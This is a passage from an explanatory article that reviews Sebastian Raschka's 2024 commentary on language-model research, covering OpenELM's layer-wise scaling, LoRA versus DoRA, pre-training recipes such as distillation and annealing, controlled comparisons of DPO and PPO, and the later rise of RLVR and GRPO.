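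The comparison cannot show that layer-wise scaling caused the improvement. OpenELM also differs from OLMo in its training data, tokenizer, normalization and number of layers, and its final model is an average of the last five checkpoints. Raschka wished the developers had trained the same model with and without layer-wise scaling on the same data, though he understood that this would have been expensive. He pointed readers to ablations in *DeLighT* (2020), the paper that introduced the idea, but those used a smaller dataset and an older type of transformer. DeLighT's blocks become both wider and deeper towards the output, so even a clear benefit there might not carry over to OpenELM.

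Apple's OpenELM paper lists every training dataset and the number of tokens taken from each, 1.8 trillion in all, but doesn't explain how the datasets were chosen. Raschka wrote that "sharing details is different from explaining them". One of the paper's authors told him that they "did not have any rationale behind dataset sampling", except that they wanted about 2 trillion public tokens, as for Llama 2.

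His review doesn't mention that OpenELM is slower than OLMo, a drawback for models meant to run on phones. On the same graphics card, OpenELM 1.1B generated 92 tokens per second, while OLMo 1B generated 203. Mehta and colleagues attributed much of the gap to a slow implementation of RMSNorm, which OpenELM applies 113 times per token, compared with 33 normalizations in OLMo. When they switched OpenELM to OLMo's faster type of normalization, it still reached only 130 tokens per second.

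The paper also contains a comparison Raschka hadn't expected, between two finetuning methods that train few parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses $W + BA$. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, thin matrices of rank 8 together have 32,768 parameters, less than 1% of the original 4.2 million. DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) separates the length of each column of $W$ from its direction, changes the direction with LoRA and trains the length directly. Raschka had found DoRA so exciting in February that he programmed it himself.

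| OpenELM size | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 38.5% | 39.7% |
| 450M | 41.6% | 41.3% |
| 1.1B | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| 3B | 65.8% | 65.6% |

(Average accuracy on eight common-sense tests after finetuning.)

Raschka saw no noticeable difference between the two methods. The two larger models are the better evidence, because the smaller ones scored close to chance on several tests. On HellaSwag, which has four options per question, the smaller models scored about 25% with either method.

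Raschka thought layer-wise scaling "might be something that we could see more often", but it does not seem to have become common. The reports on Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 give a single set of dimensions for all the layers of each model. Apple itself lists 24 attention heads for each of the 26 layers of the on-device model it described that summer in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Its 2025 report of the same name highlighted 2-bit weights and memory sharing between layers as the on-device model's innovations.

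### Four pre-training recipes

In August, Raschka turned from architecture to training. He compared four model families whose developers had all published reports within a few weeks.

| | Tokens | Stages described | Distillation | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 7 trillion (12 trillion for the 0.5B model) | Main training, longer context | None described | Yes |
| Apple | 6.3 trillion, then 1 trillion, then 0.1 trillion | Main training, better data, longer context | On-device model only | Yes, in the last stage |
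| Gemma 2 | 2, 8 and 13 trillion for the 2B, 9B and 27B models | None | 2B and 9B models | None described |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.6 trillion | Main training, longer context, annealing | None | None described |

(All columns refer to pre-training. The Llama figure is for the 405B model.)

**Knowledge distillation** trains a small "student" model on the predictions of a larger "teacher". In ordinary pre-training, the only right answer is the token that came next in the text. After "In the", that might be "heart", although "middle" or "end" would have been reasonable too. A teacher gives each of these some probability, so the student learns more from the same sentence. For Gemma 2, Google minimised

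$$-\sum_x P_T(x \mid \text{context}) \, \log P_S(x \mid \text{context}),$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $x$. If the teacher put all its probability on the true next token, this would be ordinary pre-training.

Raschka described Google's method as similar to Apple's, but Apple's student received less information. Its training target gave a weight of 0.9 to the teacher's most likely token and 0.1 to the true token. Apple's researchers also started the student from a pruned model, made by cutting less useful parts out of a 6.4-billion-parameter model. They report that pruning improved benchmark results by up to 2% and that distillation added about 5% on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K.

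Google ran the kind of ablation Raschka had been asking for, though he doesn't mention it in the article. It trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The model trained with the teacher averaged 67.7 over three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the one trained from scratch.

The distilled model was trained on the same amount of data but used much more computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes about two. Training the student therefore took about $6 \times 2 \times 10^9 \times 5 \times 10^{11} = 6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and getting the teacher's predictions took another $2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 5 \times 10^{11} = 7 \times 10^{21}$, not counting the teacher's own training. With that total, Google could have trained the 2B model from scratch on twice as many tokens.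 Distillation makes the most sense for a company that is short of good data or already has a suitable teacher.

Another drawback Raschka mentioned is the space needed to store the teacher's predictions. With a vocabulary of 256,000, a full set of probabilities for 8 trillion tokens would be about $2 \times 10^{18}$ numbers. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes small models whose developers reduced the space needed by distilling only from the teacher's most likely tokens. Raschka remarked that distillation was becoming more common in pre-training, and he judged the direction of small models well.

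**Context lengthening** lets a model take more text into account at once. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. Developers therefore do most of the training on short passages and switch to long ones near the end. They usually also adjust how the model represents positions. Many models rotate parts of each token's vector by angles that depend on its position, and slower rotations help them handle positions that are farther apart. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both changes. The developers increased the context length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and raised the number that controls the rotations from 10,000 to 1 million.

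Meta extended Llama 3's context window from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion training tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta moved to the next step only when the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could find a fact planted anywhere in a long one.

**Annealing** means gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. The learning rate sets how much each batch changes the parameters. Developers often save their best data for this phase. OLMo's developers had tried a simple version, with 1,000 extra steps on the usual data, and found that it improved the model.

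Raschka's account of annealing in Llama 3.1 contains some mistakes. He says the annealing dataset had 40 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the total, but 40 billion is about 0.26% of 15.6 trillion. The 40 billion figure also comes from a different experiment, in which Meta's researchers tested the quality of a new dataset by annealing a half-trained 8B model on a mixture that was 30% new data. Raschka's example of the benefits, higher scores on GSM8K and MATH after annealing on their training questions, comes from another separate test. The 8B model gained 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405B model's gains were negligible, and Meta kept such questions out of its actual annealing data.

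Meta reports using 40 million tokens for the real annealing phase, and Raschka repeats the figure. It is hard to believe, because Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of the training, so 40 million would allow only two or three updates. That is too few to lower the learning rate gradually or average several checkpoints, as Meta says it did. The figure may be a misprint for 40 billion.

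### Raschka's trends

Raschka concluded that all four families used multi-stage pre-training. Earlier in the same article, however, he had written that Google either did not use it for Gemma 2 or did not describe it. Google quite likely used it without describing it. The *Gemma 2* paper covers only the parts of pre-training that differ from the first Gemma, and Google had already changed the data mixture while training the first Gemma. But Google describes no context lengthening for either generation, and both have a context of 8,192 tokens. Multi-stage pre-training is therefore well documented for three of the four families.

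Another trend was to filter text carefully rather than collect as much as possible. Raschka wrote that "more is better, but only if it meets certain quality standards". The best evidence comes from Alibaba, where Yang and colleagues relaxed their quality filter and their dataset grew from 7 to 12 trillion tokens. A model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. They do not publish the scores or the size of the model, and the experiment shows only that adding weaker text did not help much. Another 5 trillion tokens of good text might have helped more. Apple's researchers state that quality matters much more than quantity, but they give no numbers in their discussion of the data.

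For Llama 3.1, Meta used about twice as many tokens as Alibaba and also filtered its data heavily, using classifiers trained on Llama 2's labels for web pages. It did not disclose the dataset itself but did disclose the final mixture, which was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

Raschka chose to focus on architecture in his later reviews, so they mostly cannot confirm the trends in training, though they do support his complaint about disclosure. In the comparison he began in 2025 and was still updating in April 2026, he writes that datasets and training techniques are "often not well documented". Ablations remained a problem even for the most open developers. The OLMo 2 team moved its normalization layers and showed that training became more stable, but it also added a second kind of normalization in the same experiment, so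 Raschka could not tell how much the move had contributed.

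## A controlled comparison: is DPO better than PPO?

In March 2024 Raschka noticed that models tuned with DPO filled the top places on most leaderboards, but he doubted that this was strong evidence for DPO. Many more people had used DPO than PPO because it is easier to use. If 95 of 100 comparable models use DPO and the two methods work equally well, a DPO model will come first 95% of the time. The original DPO paper reported good results against PPO, but Raschka took them with "a grain of salt" because PPO is harder to train well. He knew of no DPO model and PPO model that shared the same architecture and training data, and he hoped someone would run the experiment. About two weeks later, a paper reported such an experiment.

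### How the two methods work

Both methods start from a finetuned model and a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In theory they also pursue the same objective. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training should maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the finetuned model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Without it, the model could end up producing odd text that happens to score well. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

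RLHF with PPO begins by training a reward model on the pairs. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. PPO then repeats a loop:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the drift penalty.
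3. Another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. The difference between the actual and expected scores is the answer's advantage.
4. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and the developers finetune it on the answer that the reward model scores highest.

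DPO does without a separate reward model, thanks to some algebra. The policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, so a model's own probabilities imply a reward for every answer. The $Z$ term is the same for two answers to the same prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the implied rewards into the loss that would otherwise train the reward model:

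$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

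In March Raschka explained that a higher $\beta$ expresses preferences more strongly. This is true of the loss when the probabilities are fixed, but a higher $\beta$ also keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.2$, the loss falls to 0.626 when the chosen answer is only 41% more likely and the rejected one 29% less likely.

DPO takes less compute than PPO because it needs no reward model or value model and skips the slow step of generating answers during training. The drawback is that it learns only from answers collected beforehand.

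### The experiments

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues tested both methods on conversation and programming. For conversation, they trained Llama 2 7B on the public datasets HH-RLHF (170,000 comparisons of assistant answers) and SafeRLHF (over 30,000 comparisons labelled for helpfulness and safety). For programming, they used Code Llama, Meta's model for code, on competition problems from the APPS and CodeContest datasets. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or software tests label them, and DPO trains the model on the labelled answers.

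| Test | Finetuned only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

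(The programming results are for the 34B model. On APPS it had five attempts per problem. On CodeContest it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.)

The evidence for PPO in ordinary conversation is fairly weak. A reward model not used in training gave PPO the highest score, but when GPT-4 directly compared answers to 100 prompts, it preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO's answers, by 45 to 29.

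PPO's advantage on SafeRLHF was in helpfulness. Iterative DPO gave safe answers slightly more often, which contradicts the abstract's claim that PPO surpassed the other methods "in all cases". The 95.8% for ordinary DPO matches a run in which Xu and colleagues had first finetuned the model on safe answers and removed every pair whose two answers had the same safety label. This filtering made the model safer but less helpful. When they removed only the pairs with two unsafe answers, DPO reached +2.46 for helpfulness and 80.8% for safety. With the same filter, PPO did better on both, at +5.88 and 92.6%.

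PPO did best on programming. It scored 22.4% on CodeContest, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. But AlphaCode was slightly ahead on the validation problems, by 21.0% to 19.7%, and it started from a different base model, so the rise from 15.2% to 22.4% is a better measure of what PPO contributed. Model size also mattered, since PPO left the 7B model slightly worse on APPS than finetuning alone had.

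DPO's score of zero on CodeContest is harder to interpret. The model began to write meaningless code after one pass through the data, which shows that this training run failed but not that DPO can't work for programming. The two methods also trained on different programs. DPO used correct and incorrect ones from the dataset, while PPO used ones the model wrote during training, with a reward of 10 for each that passed all the tests. Iterative DPO on APPS is closer to PPO, since it also used the model's own programs and the tests, and it still did worse than finetuning alone at all three model sizes.

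Xu and colleagues had to improve PPO considerably before it outperformed DPO. With a batch of 64 answers per update, basic PPO cut the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO. A team that stopped there would have concluded that DPO was better. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. In a separate test on the 13B model, scores rose with batch size at every level of difficulty.

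### An answer nobody compared

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a theoretical weakness, using a small example in which a model can give three answers. The reference model gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. The preference data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the new probabilities of the first and second answers. The DPO loss is then

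$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right),$$

which falls to its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. One solution gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The preferred answer has become much less likely than before, and the model now mostly gives an answer that nobody evaluated. The RLHF objective rules this out, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a number, and zero times anything is zero.

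Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so RLHF offers weaker protection in practice. Suppose the third answer had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would make it more likely than the first answer if the reward model scored it more than about 1.3 points higher, and a reward model not trained on such answers might score it that high. DPO doesn't have to end up at the bad solution either, but a milder form of the problem does occur. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta added a term to the DPO loss for Llama 3.1 partly to stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

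### Raschka's summary and advice

Raschka wrote in his April review that the paper "finally answers" one of his key questions. His main takeaway, that PPO is generally better, is more accurate than the abstract's claim that it is better "in all cases". He also reported that out-of-distribution data harms DPO more, by which he meant preference data that differs from the supervised finetuning data.

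Xu and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a mismatch between the preference data and the answers the model itself tends to write. Different finetuning data is one cause. When they finetuned a model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then applied DPO with SafeRLHF, 55.4% of its answers were safe. Finetuning on safe SafeRLHF answers first raised this to 71.8%. Raschka recommends this remedy, and his definition explains why it works, but not why iterative DPO works, since in iterative DPO the developers leave the finetuning unchanged and collect new comparisons of the model's own answers. Iterative DPO raised the safety rate to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

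He was also imprecise about the moving average. He listed "parameter updates via an exponential moving average" among the keys to good PPO results, which could suggest averaging the model being trained. In the paper, the average updates the reference model, which slowly follows the model being trained. A fixed reference model would keep the model being trained close to its starting point, which can hurt performance on difficult tasks.

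Raschka advised readers to use PPO if they had true reward labels or could download a reward model suited to their task, and otherwise to use DPO because it is simpler. This advice fits the results well. PPO's largest gains came on programming, where tests supplied the reward, and its advantage in ordinary conversation may not justify the extra work. Raschka also expected DPO to remain popular because it is easier to implement.

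### What developers used

In April, Raschka presented the Llama 3 recipe as a sequence, with arrows leading from supervised finetuning to rejection sampling, PPO and then DPO. Meta's announcement doesn't support that sequence, since it calls the approach "a combination" of the four methods and gives no order (Meta, 2024). Interconnects' *Llama 3* lists the same methods with DPO before PPO.

By July the recipe had changed or Meta had described it more precisely. The Llama 3.1 models went through six rounds of supervised finetuning and DPO. For the finetuning data, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt and a reward model selected the best. Meta's researchers tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions, though they give no scores for this. For DPO they used mainly the newest human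 comparisons, collected from the best models of previous rounds, so that the data stayed close to what the current model would generate. Xu and colleagues had found that this helps DPO.

In his review of the year, Raschka wrote that the Llama 3 models used DPO, whereas Llama 2 had used PPO. That is right for Llama 3.1, but according to Meta's announcement, the first Llama 3 models, released in April, used both.

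The other summer releases also used different methods. By Raschka's account, Alibaba applied DPO to Qwen 2 in two stages, first with an existing dataset and then with new answers that a reward model compared during training. He says people often call the second stage rejection sampling, but Alibaba used the comparisons for DPO, whereas Meta finetuned on the winning answers. Google used reinforcement learning for Gemma 2, with a reward model ten times larger than the model being trained, and averaged several of the resulting models.

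Apple combined the most methods. It trained separate models with supervised finetuning, rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning, and had people compare their answers. It then used a reward model trained on those judgements to pick the best answer to each prompt, and trained its on-device model on more than a million of the selected answers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that DPO and reinforcement learning were better for mathematics, while rejection sampling was better for writing and following instructions.

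For reinforcement learning, Apple replaced PPO's value model with a comparison between answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first has an advantage of 2, because the other three average 1. Apple also used mirror descent to limit each update, and found the combination more effective than PPO. Raschka reported this preference in August, but by the end of the year he listed Apple among the developers that used "both PPO and DPO", when "reinforcement learning and DPO" would have been accurate.

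Raschka concluded in August that there was no consensus on DPO or RLHF. That is a fair reading of the four recipes, since two relied on DPO, one on reinforcement learning and one on both.

### A second comparison

In June 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues published a broader test, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13B model based on Llama 2 with both methods on each of five preference datasets and evaluated the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but its overall lead was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, built from Chatbot Arena votes, on which DPO did very badly.

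The choice of data mattered much more. With DPO alone, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The highest score came from a synthetic dataset in which a model had rated each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Someone with a poor dataset would gain far more by replacing it than by switching to PPO.

Raschka's later view is closer to these results than to the large gaps in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. At the end of 2024, he wrote that PPO "might have a slight edge" in performance but that DPO was, as far as he knew, much more widely used. His forecast held up for the rest of that year. In early 2025, Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* listed "DPO vs. PPO" among the debates researchers had been settling in 2024.

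Theorists continued to study the question. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* appeared in 2025 and cites a 2026 conference paper, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*. DPO's derivation assumes that the model can match the optimal policy exactly. A real model may not be able to, and then the model with the lowest DPO loss may not be the one that scores highest on the RLHF objective.

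### Rewards a program can check

Raschka's other example of a model trained with both methods was Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Its developers used DPO to teach preferences, then PPO for tasks with answers that a program could check, a step known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A mathematics answer earns a reward if it matches the known solution, and code earns one if it passes its tests. Xu and colleagues had also used test results as the reward when they trained models with PPO on APPS.

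RLVR became much better known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops PPO's value model and compares several answers to the same prompt, much as Apple had done. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1 each, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.7$ and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt provides no learning signal.

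In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Raschka predicted that training for reasoning would become standard. By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Raschka's review of 2025 described RLVR and GRPO as the year's dominant training approach, according to daily.dev's *Best of Reinforcement Learning December 2025* (2025).

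His April 2024 advice to use reinforcement learning where true rewards exist therefore anticipated the method's main use a year later, although he had not predicted how important it would become. He was less right about the algorithm, since GRPO largely replaced PPO in this work. Implementation details may matter more than the difference between the two, as they did when Xu and colleagues tuned PPO. *Tricks or Traps?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that PPO's basic loss outperformed GRPO when used with two added techniques and no value model.

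Checkable rewards don't help with questions such as which laptop to buy, so developers still need preference tuning. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still go through a lot of RLHF. Raschka explains in his later Manning book on reasoning models that developers may do preference tuning before or after reasoning training, or alternate between the two.
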